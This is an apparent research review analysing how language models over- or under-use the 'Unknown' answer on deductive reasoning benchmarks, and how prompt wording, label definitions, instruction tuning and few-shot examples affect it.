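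The team calls 32% a strict lower bound, but that holds only if guesses are right no more than half the time. If they are right 60% of the time, α falls to about 15%. An incomplete proof might improve the guesses by making one verdict look more likely than the other. The withheld items might also be unbalanced. If most of them were False items, a model that answered False whenever it failed to find a proof would be right more than half the time, even with no evidence about the individual item.

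Besides removing the Unknown option, the forced rerun used a follow-up message that urged the model to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes" and stated that the question could be reasoned out, which amounts to telling it that Unknown was wrong. The model also still had its first reasoning in view, so some of the 66% may reflect work done on the second attempt. As a rough check, the models had been right on about 58% of the withheld items under the original two-way prompt. With that figure, the same formula gives a known share of about 15%, half the team's estimate.

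Removing Unknown also changes what False means. With only two options, a model may reasonably answer False for anything it cannot prove, as under the closed-world assumption. It will then be marked correct on False items that it has not refuted.

One FOLIO item the team discusses seems to be such a case. Its premises include "Jack is either a human or a phone" and "All iPhones are cell phones", and others imply that Jack is human and that every cell phone is a phone. The conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and the correct label is False. When Unknown was available, GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises did not force Jack to be an iPhone, since he could be human without being a phone, and answered "Uncertain". Without the option, it answered False.

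This reasoning supports Unknown, which is the correct answer if the "or" in "either a human or a phone" allows both. Ling and colleagues read it as reaching False and then abandoning it at the last moment, but a situation in which Jack is not an iPhone shows only that the conclusion isn't True. To reach False, the model would have had to treat the "or" as exclusive and infer that Jack, being human, cannot be a phone and therefore cannot be an iPhone, which it never did.

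### The reasoning compared with the final answer

The team also makes a stronger claim, that the models' reasoning preserves the correct answer and a late stage of processing overrides it. To support this, they gave each written chain of thought to DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another. DeBERTa failed to recover the correct label from 34.4% of the chains written without the Unknown option and from 37.0% of those written with it. On the same items, adding the option lowered the accuracy of the final answers by 19.8 points. The option therefore seems to have changed the answers a great deal with little change to the reasoning.

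However, most of those chains belong to items that the models went on to answer. On the items they labelled Unknown, DeBERTa read the correct verdict from 40.6% of the chains, the opposite verdict from 37.4% and no verdict from 22.1%. When it found a verdict, the verdict was correct 52.0% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and base the claim on the forced rerun instead.

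The method is also biased towards finding a verdict. DeBERTa can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the team divided long chains into overlapping passages and used whichever passage gave the strongest evidence for or against the conclusion. A chain that considers a possible proof, rejects it and ends undecided could easily be counted as reaching a verdict. This may partly explain why so few chains appeared undecided even though all of them ended in Unknown.

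An FLD item from the same paper suggests a different mechanism. The conclusion is "Kendra is presidential", and one rule makes her presidential if "that greenbottle is a thirstiness". Without the Unknown option, GPT-5.4-nano started from a fact about "that eccentric" and applied four rules in turn to reach the conclusion. With the option, it found the final rule and looked for a fact stating outright that the greenbottle was a thirstiness. It found none and answered Unknown without trying to derive that fact.

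In that example, the model stopped searching once it had an acceptable way to stop, rather than finishing a proof and then overriding it. A prompt that makes the model search longer would help with an abandoned search but not with an answer the model had already found and then suppressed. One example can't show which is more common. The trace results fit abandoned searches at least as well as suppressed answers, since the chains for withheld items got worse when "Unknown" was offered. DeBERTa failed to recover the correct label from 59.4% of them, up from 49.7% for the same items without the option.

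### Base and instruction-tuned models

To find where the behaviour comes from, Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google, at four sizes. In the two smallest, E2B and E4B, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the false-Unknown rate. On FLD, the false-Unknown rate rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. With increasing model size, the rate fell in the tuned versions and rose in the base versions. At 26B-A4B and 31B, the two rates were close, but the tuned versions were still more accurate.

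The team also examined three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, one was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and one was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers. The team used a technique called the logit lens to convert each version's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next word. Adding the option raised the log-odds of Unknown against the two verdicts by an average of 13.9 over the last eight layers in the fine-tuned version, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in the version trained with reinforcement learning.

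They conclude that instruction tuning, especially supervised fine-tuning, teaches models the habit by rewarding them for abstaining on hard questions as much as on unanswerable ones.

The Gemma results fit this account, but the comparison used only determinate items. It shows that tuning made the small models produce more false Unknowns, and doesn't show whether they also produced more correct ones. If they did, tuning may have taught them to use a label that the base models rarely chose. Base models also continue the prompt as ordinary text, and any list of options may influence them less.

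The Olmo measurements have a similar weakness. A model that follows instructions well will almost never write UNKNOWN when the prompt permits only PROVED and DISPROVED, but will give it substantial probability once the prompt lists it. The log-odds of UNKNOWN would therefore jump even if the model still chose the right verdict. Those prompts also required a one-word answer with no reasoning, unlike the main experiment. The logit lens barely separated items that the fine-tuned model wrongly labelled Unknown from items that it got wrong even without the option. The two groups differed by only 1.0, whereas adding the option shifted the final-layer reading by 11.7.

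*AbstentionBench* found the opposite problem after a different kind of training. Fine-tuning models for reasoning reduced their abstention by an average of 24% on questions that mostly had no proper answer. Ling and colleagues think the findings are compatible, because training could leave models too willing to answer some questions and too reluctant to answer others. Supervised fine-tuning and reasoning training may also push the threshold in opposite directions. The small shift in the Olmo version trained by reinforcement learning is weak evidence for this.

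It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest models. The three commercial models in the main test are small or inexpensive versions, and the Gemma results suggest that tuning does less damage in larger models. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave many false Unknowns on FOLIO in the test by Huang and colleagues, although that test barred them from writing out their reasoning. In a late note, Ling and colleagues disclose that they accessed the models through a partner company's servers, where the models performed very differently from the public versions for reasons still under investigation. Comparisons between prompts on the same servers remain meaningful, but the rates in the table may not describe the public versions.

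### When the prompt leaves out an option that is needed

*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), the newer version of the Instruction Boundary study, tested the effect of removing Unknown from the prompt on five models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five are well behind current models.

The full prompt listed three numbered options, "can be proven", "can be disproved" and "cannot be determined", and told the model to consider whether the facts might be insufficient. With this prompt, Claude answered Unknown on 18.8% of items and Llama on 69.2%, although Unknown was the correct answer on 50%. GPT-4o and Llama almost never answered that a statement could be disproved.

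The shortened prompt dropped the third option and the hint about insufficient facts, and asked for "1 or 2". Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points, from about 49% to about 45%. This drop is surprisingly small, because a model that followed the shortened prompt would get every Unknown item wrong and could score at most 50%. Yet Unknown recall rose for three of the five models.

The models were evidently writing replies outside the permitted options, and the scoring credited them. A program first searched each reply for keywords, and a second language model classified the replies that contained none. This second model was instructed to count any expression of uncertainty, insufficient information or inability to judge as Unknown. So a model that wrote that the facts were inconclusive, instead of answering "1 or 2", was marked correct on an Unknown item.

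Whether volunteering the missing answer counts as success depends on how the reply is used. A person reading it would learn something true and useful, but a program that expects a 1 or a 2 would reject or misread it. The study treats this behavior as the ideal, and its results show that older models did it fairly often, but not reliably.

The evidence for the average loss is also weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The study gives a p-value of 0.030 for the 4.0-point drop, treating each of the five models as one observation, but the five differences in its results do not produce that value. Because there are only five models and recall did not move in the same direction in all of them, the drop could be due to chance.

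Another prompt from the study kept all three options but reduced them to the words "Proven", "disproved" and "Unknown", with no explanation or guidance. Scores fell by 8.7 points on average, about twice as much as when Unknown was removed altogether.

For the other, the researchers asked GPT-4o to polish the full prompt, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average (p = 0.089). The polished prompt printed in their appendix lists only two categories, proved and disproved, and asks for "1 or 2", so GPT-4o had apparently deleted the Unknown option. The researchers still group this prompt with those that give complete instructions, and they attribute the loss to bias introduced by polishing. Anyone who has a model rewrite a three-way prompt should check that all three answers are still there.

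## Stating the open-world rule and defining Unknown

A prompt that offers Unknown as an answer can also define when that answer is correct, but none of Ling and colleagues' prompts did. Published prompts range from a bare list of labels to a full set of definitions, and few researchers have tested how the extra wording affects models' answers.

### What an instruction can do

An instruction can restrict the model to the premises, state how to read missing information, define "Unknown", or encourage or discourage its use. In the clinic example, every nurse is vaccinated, Ana is a nurse, and Ben is not a nurse, so "Ana is vaccinated" is True and "Ben is vaccinated" is Unknown. Each type of instruction affects the model's answers on these two statements differently.

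| Purpose | Possible wording | Effect in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model to the premises | "Use only the premises." | Rules out answering True for Ben because clinics usually vaccinate their staff |
| State how to read missing information | "A statement that the premises neither prove nor refute is unknown, not false." | Rules out answering False for Ben because no premise mentions his vaccination |
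| Define the label | "Unknown means that the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation." | Rules out answering Unknown for Ana because the reasoning seems hard |
| Encourage or discourage the label | "If in doubt, answer Unknown." | Makes Unknown more likely for both Ben and Ana |

Restricting the model to the premises does not make the task open-world. The model may still answer False because the premises contain no record of Ben's vaccination, just as a traveller assumes that no train runs at a time missing from the timetable.

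Defining all three labels by entailment already implies the open-world rule. If False means that the premises entail the statement's negation, then failing to prove a statement is not enough to make it False. These definitions would be wrong for a closed-world task, where False also covers statements that the premises fail to prove.

None of these instructions corrects a faulty inference. A model that interprets "every nurse is vaccinated" as "only nurses are vaccinated" will treat the statement about Ben as disproved and answer False, even with a perfect definition of Unknown. A definition also won't fix a model's failure to apply the rule about nurses to Ana, although it may make the model less likely to stop reasoning too early.

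Unlike the other three instructions, encouragement adds no information about which items are Unknown. One prompt for PaLM 2 stressed that "nothing follows" was a possible answer. Huang and colleagues discouraged Unknown unless the premises left both sides possible. In signal detection terms, pure encouragement should mainly move the criterion. The other three instructions could also raise sensitivity, because they describe the distinction the model has to make.

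### What published prompts leave ambiguous

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, used one of the barest prompts. Their study is about steering a model's internal activations, so they used the prompt only to collect answers. For FOLIO, they addressed the model as "a careful logician", asked for "classical deductive reasoning" step by step, and required a last line reading True, False or Uncertain. The prompt did not define the labels or state a rule for missing information.

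The team used the phrase "classical deductive reasoning" in both its open-world prompt and its prompt for the closed-world version of ProofWriter, where an unproved statement counts as false. A logician could infer the open-world rule from the phrase, since classical logic never treats a statement as false merely because no proof exists. The closed-world prompt differs only in omitting Uncertain from the answers, so a model has to infer the closed-world rule from the missing option. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, five small open models averaged 56.7% on this roughly balanced two-way test, not far above chance. Leaving the rule unstated may have lowered the scores, as may the models' size and a length limit that made unfinished answers count as wrong.

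Both ProofWriter prompts also limit the reasoning to 25 steps and instruct the model to give its "best judgment" if it cannot finish. In the open-world version, this could mean choosing whichever of True and False seems more likely, or answering Uncertain because no proof has been found. Two models with the same incomplete reasoning could therefore give different answers while both following the prompt. The test items needed only three steps of inference, so this instruction should matter mostly for models that take many unnecessary steps.

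*Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2025) defines each label in its prompt. The prompt tells the model to use only the premises and not world knowledge. It defines a statement as True if the premises entail it and False if they contradict it, but Unknown "if you cannot determine the truth value of the statement from the premises".

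The first two definitions describe how the statement relates to the premises, whereas the third mentions the model. If "cannot determine" means that nobody could determine the answer from these premises, Unknown is wrong for Ana. If it means that this model failed to determine the answer, Unknown is correct whenever the model fails. The prompt allows both readings, so its Unknown label covers both statements that the premises leave open and statements that the model could not resolve.

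How the prompt is read matters here because the study's dataset, LogicTree, contains only True and False items. He and colleagues excluded Unknown as a correct label because they thought it inflated the accuracy of models that default to it. They still let models answer Unknown to reduce random guessing, so every Unknown on this dataset is a false Unknown. GPT-o4-mini averaged 26% accuracy, only slightly above GPT-4o's 22%. He and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to too many Unknowns. Its precision on True and False answers was much higher than other models'. Under the second reading of the prompt, GPT-o4-mini was following instructions when it answered Unknown.

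*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies disagreement between human annotators in natural language inference, a task in which a model judges whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. Its prompt defines neutral more carefully, as a premise that "does not provide enough information" to decide whether the hypothesis is true or false. This definition attributes the lack of information to the premise. However, the prompt has no instruction to ignore world knowledge, so a model could still answer True for Ben.

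A definition could avoid these ambiguities by stating that Unknown means the premises prove neither the statement nor its negation, and that a long or difficult proof is no reason to choose Unknown. The instruction from Huang and colleagues comes fairly close, but both models they tested still gave many false Unknowns when they had to answer without written reasoning. They did not test the prompt without the instruction, so the instruction may still have helped.

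### ClosureBench: the same facts under different rules

ClosureBench, from Belardinelli and colleagues, tests whether models follow a stated rule for missing information. It has 320 scenarios in eight fields, including hospital access, procurement review and robotics. Each scenario appears under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules, which makes 960 items. The three versions of a scenario have the same facts, rules of inference and statement to judge, and differ only in the rule for missing information and the list of complete predicates.

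A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is a nurse", and declaring it complete means that the premises list every case. The local closed-world rule is useful when some records are complete and others are not. Suppose a clinic has a full list of its nurses but incomplete vaccination records. If Dev appears in neither, "Dev is a nurse" is False, but "Dev is vaccinated" is Unknown.

A program labels each item as follows:

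1. It applies the rules of inference to the facts until nothing new follows. If the target statement is among the results, the label is True.
2. Otherwise, if the premises explicitly state that the target is false, the label is False.
3. Otherwise the target is missing. The label is then Unknown under the open-world rule and False under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, it is False if the target's predicate is complete and Unknown if it is not.

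In one scenario, the only fact is that Service F passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The target is "Service F may deploy to production". No fact mentions approval, so the rule does not apply and the program cannot derive the target. The premises do not deny it either, so the label depends on how the prompt treats missing information:

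| Version | Predicates declared complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | None | Unknown |
| Closed-world | All | False |
| Local closed-world | "Has deployment approval" and "may deploy" | False |

In the local version, the answer is False because "may deploy" is complete. If only "has deployment approval" were complete, Service F would lack approval, but "Service F may deploy" would be Unknown. The rule gives one way to get permission and does not exclude others, so concluding that Service F may not deploy would be denying the antecedent, the same mistake as with Ben.

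Like forward chaining in ProofWriter, this procedure uses each rule in one direction only. The prompt explains this, so a model has the information it needs to reproduce the labels. Using rules in one direction also means that an open-world item can be False only if the premises explicitly contain the negation, which makes disproof much easier than in FOLIO or FLD.

In 192 of the scenarios, called core scenarios, the target is missing, so the correct answer depends on the rule. The other 128 are controls. Their premises entail the target in half the cases and explicitly deny it in the other half, so the answer is the same under every rule. Core switch accuracy is the share of core scenarios in which a model gets all three versions right.

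### How well models obeyed the rule

The team tested six models at temperature 0, with three runs each. The prompt asked for the answer and then a rationale, so a model that kept to this order wrote no explanation before committing itself. Accuracy on the open-world items ranged from 87% to 100% and on the closed-world items from 69% to nearly 100%. Overall accuracy and the results that depend most on the rule were as follows:

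| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Local rule, complete predicate | Local rule, open predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

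The last two columns cover only core scenarios, where the correct answer is False if the predicate is complete and Unknown if it is open.

Overall accuracy overstates how well the models follow instructions. A model that treated missing information as unknown in every version would score 70%. It would correctly answer all 384 control items, the 192 open-world core items, and the 96 local core items whose predicate is open. Llama 4 Scout scored only 1.2 points higher.

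The paper also reports a fixed strategy with 90% overall accuracy and 0% core switch accuracy, but these figures are incompatible. With 0% core switch accuracy, the strategy fails at least one version of every core scenario. That makes at least 192 errors in 960 items, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

The high open-world scores show that models usually answer Unknown when it is correct, but they also answer Unknown when it is not. Under the local rule, Mistral Medium had an Unknown recall of 100% in core scenarios and a false-Unknown rate of about 43%. Of its roughly 42 errors per run across the whole benchmark, about 41 were on local items whose predicate was complete. Both DeepSeek models show the same pattern. The closed-world results also suggest that at least the weakest model answers False too rarely. Always answering False would score 80% on those items, 11 points more than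 that model scored.

Ambiguous wording is an unlikely cause. The prompt lists the complete predicates and includes the rule that a missing statement with such a predicate is false, which "does not require an explicit negative fact". Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, followed these instructions almost perfectly, so the items are clear enough to solve. It also did better than both of the newer DeepSeek models, which suggests that following such a rule depends on more than general ability.

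The results were less stable at temperature 1. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point for four models, but core switch accuracy fell by 9.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 16.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### When the answer is an action

Belardinelli and colleagues also matched each of the three answers to a decision. The model had to approve a request when the target was True, deny it when the target was False, and ask for more information when the target was Unknown. In the deployment example, the model should ask for more information under the open-world rule and deny the request under the other two rules.

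A false Unknown is now a needless request for information. When denial was correct under the rule for missing information, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information in 45.6% of cases and Mistral Small in 39.0%. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models did so in 21% to 23%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. These rates combine closed-world and local items, so they do not show how often the error occurred under each rule.

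Another extension changes the rule during a conversation. All predicates are open in the first turn and complete in the second. The third turn replaces the full list of complete predicates with a shorter one, which still includes the target's predicate in half of the 100 conversations. The answer in that half should stay False, but Llama 4 Scout went back to Unknown in 97.3% of cases, Mistral Small in 78.7% and Mistral Medium in 33.3%. All the models had handled the change from open to complete almost perfectly. Some may have treated the shorter list as a sign that information was missing again, even though it still included the target's predicate.

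Models can also answer False when the correct answer is Unknown. In a third extension, one source is complete for certain predicates and another is only partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as proof of falsity in 29.7% of the relevant cases, and failed to treat absence from the complete source as false in only 4.7%. The same model had overused Unknown in the basic test, so the form of the task can reverse the direction of the error even when the question about missing information is the same.

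### What ClosureBench can't show

Every ClosureBench prompt states a rule for missing information. Comparing the versions shows whether a model changes its answer when the rule changes, but it can't show how much adding the open-world rule to a prompt improves accuracy. A model that gets 95% of the open-world items right might have scored 60% or 95% without the rule.

The items are also short and templated, with the facts, rules and complete predicates in labelled lists. In a contract or a FOLIO story, a model must first work out what the text states and which rules apply. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, so good results on their items may not carry over to contracts or stories.

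### Adding the rule to a prompt without it

No published experiment on FOLIO or ProofWriter appears to have added only an open-world rule or a definition of Unknown to a prompt and reported both Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate. The Instruction Boundary study came close. One of its prompts named the three options without explaining them, but it also left out the hint that the facts might be insufficient, so the effects of the two omissions can't be separated.

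The best before-and-after evidence comes from a related task with two labels. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an item's absence from some evidence justified a negative answer. In one example, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and none of three listed titles contains the phrase. The answer is no if the titles come from the conference's "master index", but Unknown if they come from a "highlights digest", which may omit papers.

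The main test has 2,500 such pairs, with the same question and facts in both versions. All the prompts told the model to use only the evidence, and even the baseline asked whether the absence justified a negative answer. The second prompt added a rule to answer negatively only when the evidence was complete for the exact scope of the question, and to answer Unknown otherwise. The third also told the model to choose Unknown if it was unsure whether the evidence was complete. In the table below, the false-Unknown rate is the share of items with complete evidence that received Unknown, and d′ and c are calculated from the reported rates.

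| Model | Prompt | Unknown recall | False-Unknown rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Baseline | 62.8% | 21.6% | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | With rule | 73.1% | 13.2% | 1.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | With rule and default to Unknown | 87.0% | 30.6% | 1.63 | −0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Baseline | 59.2% | 11.8% | 1.42 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With rule | 86.7% | 19.6% | 1.97 | −0.13 |
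| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With rule and default to Unknown | 87.9% | 21.7% | 1.95 | −0.19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Baseline | 24.0% | 0.9% | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-4-12B | With rule | 55.4% | 5.4% | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | With rule and default to Unknown | 69.0% | 6.8% | 1.99 | 0.50 |

Adding the rule raised each model's average accuracy on the two labels by 9 to 14 points, but for different reasons. Both of Qwen's error rates fell while its criterion barely changed, which is consistent with better judgement. Haiku's Unknown recall rose by 27.5 points, but its rate of false Unknowns also rose, by 7.8 points. Its sensitivity increased as well.

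Gemma gained the most accuracy, but its sensitivity hardly changed. Lowering its threshold enough to produce the same false-Unknown rate would have raised recall to about 52%, which accounts for 28 of the 31 points gained. The estimate is rough because it depends on a baseline rate close to zero and assumes equal widths.

Adding a default to Unknown was closer to pure encouragement to give that answer. It moved Qwen's criterion by more than half a standard deviation, and Qwen's accuracy fell slightly. It had little effect on Haiku. Gemma benefited because it had still been answering Unknown too rarely. Gemma's sensitivity also rose, so encouragement can change sensitivity as well as the criterion.

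The rule itself clearly improved sensitivity in two of the three models, so Min and colleagues seem too pessimistic about it when they conclude that prompting mostly shifts errors from one type to the other. But the improvement varied widely between items. When the text stated explicitly whether a list was complete or partial, the share of pairs Haiku got fully right rose from 38.0% to 97.8%. When Haiku had to infer this from a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest", the share rose only from 9.3% to 10.6%. Gemma got none of these implicit pairs right under either prompt.

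The rule helped models use information about completeness once they had recognised it, but did little to help them recognise it. A definition of Unknown may be similarly limited in deduction. It can specify the answer when no proof exists, but the model still has to work out whether one exists.

The gains also failed to carry over to real documents. The team made lists of titles from real conference proceedings and varied whether the lists covered the whole scope of the question. With the rule, Qwen answered Unknown to every item, so its false-Unknown rate rose from 65% to 100%. Haiku answered Unknown much less often with the rule, which cut its false-Unknown rate from 37.2% to 0.8% but also lowered its Unknown recall from about 42% to 18%.

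This task is in some ways simpler than three-way deduction, since it has no True label and needs no chain of inference. The added wording also combines a rule for missing information with definitions of both labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the definitions.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested definitions of all three labels on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random answers.

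| Model | Without definitions | With fixed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Defining the labels made all four models worse. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models already understood the labels well and that the definitions interfered. The definitions may also have been stricter than the dataset's labelling. The people who labelled e-SNLI judged everyday descriptions and may have accepted a conclusion as entailed when it was only very likely. A model that took "necessarily follows" literally would then answer neutral more often and score lower. The study gives no error rates for individual labels, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

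The wording of the definition may also matter. The paper describes neutral in one place as neither entailed nor contradicted, and in another as a hypothesis that "might be true" given the premise. The second description also fits every entailed hypothesis, because anything that must be true is also possible.

The team also swapped the definitions among the labels, for example attaching the definition of neutral to "contradiction". A model that classified perfectly by the swapped definitions would score about −0.2 on average if the three labels were equally common. GPT-4 scored 0.74, compared with 0.83 when the definitions matched the labels, and the other models' scores also fell only slightly. The models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels despite the new definitions. They are well behind current models, but the result shows that a definition in a prompt can have little influence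 on the answers.

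## Solved examples that include Unknown cases

A few-shot prompt can show a model how to use "Unknown" instead of defining it. The model must then infer what the label means, usually from only a handful of examples. It may learn to recognise when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement, or it may only learn to answer "Unknown" more often.

### What an Unknown example could teach

An example built on the clinic premises can give only the label:

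> **Premises:** Every nurse in the clinic is vaccinated. Ana is a nurse. Ben is not a nurse.
> **Conclusion:** Ben is vaccinated.
> **Answer:** Unknown

It can also name the missing link:

> **Premises:** Every nurse in the clinic is vaccinated. Ana is a nurse. Ben is not a nurse.
> **Conclusion:** Ben is vaccinated.
> **Answer:** The only premise about vaccination covers nurses, and Ben is not a nurse, so he may or may not be vaccinated. The answer is Unknown.

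The label-only version is consistent with many rules, including bad ones such as "answer Unknown when a premise contains the word 'not'". The explained version excludes that rule, but because it names only one missing link, it could teach a model to answer Unknown as soon as one route to the conclusion fails. If the premises also included "Everyone on the night shift is vaccinated" and "Ben is on the night shift", the answer would be True, but a model that stopped at the rule about nurses would answer Unknown.

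A model could take any of three lessons from such examples, and each lesson predicts a different pattern of answers:

| Lesson | What should affect the answers | Effect on the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown is allowed | Whether the prompt has any Unknown example, especially if the instructions omit the label | Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate both rise with the first example, then level off |
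| Unknown is common, or rare | The share of Unknown examples | Both rates rise and fall with the share |
| A gap in the premises makes the answer Unknown | The content of the examples and whether their labels are correct | Sensitivity (d′) rises |

A good test would keep the labels in the prompt but attach them to the wrong examples. If accuracy stayed the same, the model could not have been learning from the examples how to recognise when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement.

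### Five examples for each syllogism

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi tested "nothing follows" examples on two small base models, LLaMA-3 8B and Pythia 1.4B. Each item had two premises and nine answer options: the eight possible conclusions about the outer terms, and "Nothing follows". The main test had ten items for each of the 64 syllogism forms, 37 of which have no valid conclusion.

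The few-shot prompts contained five solved syllogisms with invented words, as in "All shucts are gloogy", and gave answers but no explanations. The examples either came from other forms, chosen at random, or all had the same form as the test item. In the same-form prompts, if nothing followed from the test premises, all five examples had the answer "Nothing follows", so the model only needed to copy it.

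The team compared these prompts with zero-shot chain of thought, which asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples, and with fine-tuning on similar syllogisms.

| Model and method | Accuracy on "nothing follows" items | Accuracy on items with a valid conclusion | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, zero-shot chain of thought | 0.83% | 70.74% | 1.09% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, examples of other forms | 1.85% | 67.53% | 1.72% |
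| LLaMA-3 8B, examples of the same form | 1.39% | 77.16% | 3.12% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 97.13% | 94.94% | 0.31% |
| Pythia 1.4B, zero-shot chain of thought | 1.94% | 31.11% | 18.91% |
| Pythia 1.4B, examples of other forms | 1.57% | 37.41% | 28.12% |
| Pythia 1.4B, examples of the same form | 7.13% | 43.07% | 28.28% |
| Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned | 93.98% | 91.48% | 73.91% |

Examples hardly helped either model answer "Nothing follows". In one same-form prompt, the test premises were that all Siameses are felines and that all cats are felines. LLaMA-3 8B answered "Some cats are siameses", which is true but does not follow from the premises.

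LLaMA-3 8B evidently learned none of the three lessons about "Nothing follows", even though both the instructions and the answer options named the label. With examples drawn at random from other forms, about 99% of prompts would also have contained it at least once. In the same-form prompts for items with no valid conclusion, every example used it. The same-form examples did raise accuracy on items with a valid conclusion, so the model was not ignoring the examples altogether.

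The prompt may have made copying the examples harder. In the examples, the answer came directly after "Answer:", but for the test item the team inserted "Given the premises I choose the following option(s):" before the model's reply. This phrase may have suggested a list of conclusions to a base model.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the examples, because the zero-shot prompt asked for reasoning while the few-shot prompts asked for a direct answer. Isolating it would require a zero-shot prompt that also asked for a direct answer. The team limited base models to 50 tokens, so the reasoning was very short.

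### Contradictory answers and the atmosphere heuristic

The models could give several conclusions in one reply, and the team marked the reply correct if any of them was valid. A reply such as "Nothing follows. Some cats are siameses" would count as correct on a "nothing follows" item. The team also classed such replies as contradictory, along with pairs such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B". Solved examples made contradictions more common in both models.

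The lenient scoring matters most for the fine-tuned Pythia model, which combined "Nothing follows" with another conclusion in 70.47% of its replies. When only the first conclusion in each reply counted, the model's best run got 90.27% of the "nothing follows" items right but 62.59% of the others. The base LLaMA-3 8B scored about 1% or less on "nothing follows" items by this stricter measure too, whichever prompt it received.

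Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the base model's reluctance to the atmosphere heuristic, an old theory of syllogistic errors which holds that people choose a conclusion that resembles the premises. If either premise is about "some", so is the conclusion, and if either premise is negative, so is the conclusion. For example, "Some nurses are runners" and "Some runners are singers" suggest "Some nurses are singers", even though this does not follow. The heuristic produces a conclusion for every pair of premises, so someone who relied on it would never answer "Nothing follows".

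With zero-shot chain of thought, the heuristic predicted 82.97% of the wrong conclusions that LLaMA-3 8B drew on "nothing follows" items. The heuristic predicts two of the eight possible conclusions for each form, so random choices would match it 25% of the time. Pythia's errors matched it 24.37% of the time, which is about chance, so the heuristic explains LLaMA's errors well but not Pythia's.

Solved examples made LLaMA rely on the heuristic less. The share of errors that the heuristic predicted fell to 62.22% with examples of other forms and 47.88% with examples of the same form. But LLaMA mostly replaced the heuristic's conclusions with other wrong ones, not with "Nothing follows".

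### The same syllogisms after instruction tuning

The team tested few-shot prompts only on base models. They did compare base and instruction-tuned models under zero-shot chain of thought, where tuning raised accuracy on "nothing follows" items in all five pairs:

| Model | "Nothing follows" items, base → tuned | Items with a valid conclusion, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.94% → 15.28% | 31.11% → 19.26% |
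| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.06% → 10.83% | 53.70% → 32.22% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.28% → 8.06% | 53.70% → 42.22% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.83% → 30.28% | 70.74% → 78.15% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 10.28% → 32.50% | 58.89% → 54.44% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues report that tuning generally improves performance on "nothing follows" items but harms it on the rest. However, LLaMA-3 8B improved on both. LLaMA-3 70B fits the pattern, but its loss of 12 out of 270 items could be due to chance. The losses also aren't necessarily false Unknowns, because a model can fail an item where a conclusion does follow by choosing the wrong conclusion.

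Even the tuned models did worse on "nothing follows" items than people, who average about 41%. Still, results from a base model that almost never answers "nothing follows" are a poor guide to how examples affect a tuned model that regularly gives that answer.

### WorldSense: examples for chat models

In *WorldSense*, Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues (2023) tested examples on three chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama2-chat 70B. The benchmark's questions are about the order of objects, people or events. Only its "completeness" problems allow the answer that a question is impossible to decide. For instance, knowing that Paul is taller than both Jack and Marc isn't enough to decide whether Jack is taller than Marc.

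The few-shot prompts contained five solved problems that either closely resembled the test problem or differed from it in wording and subject, such as times instead of heights. A separate prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

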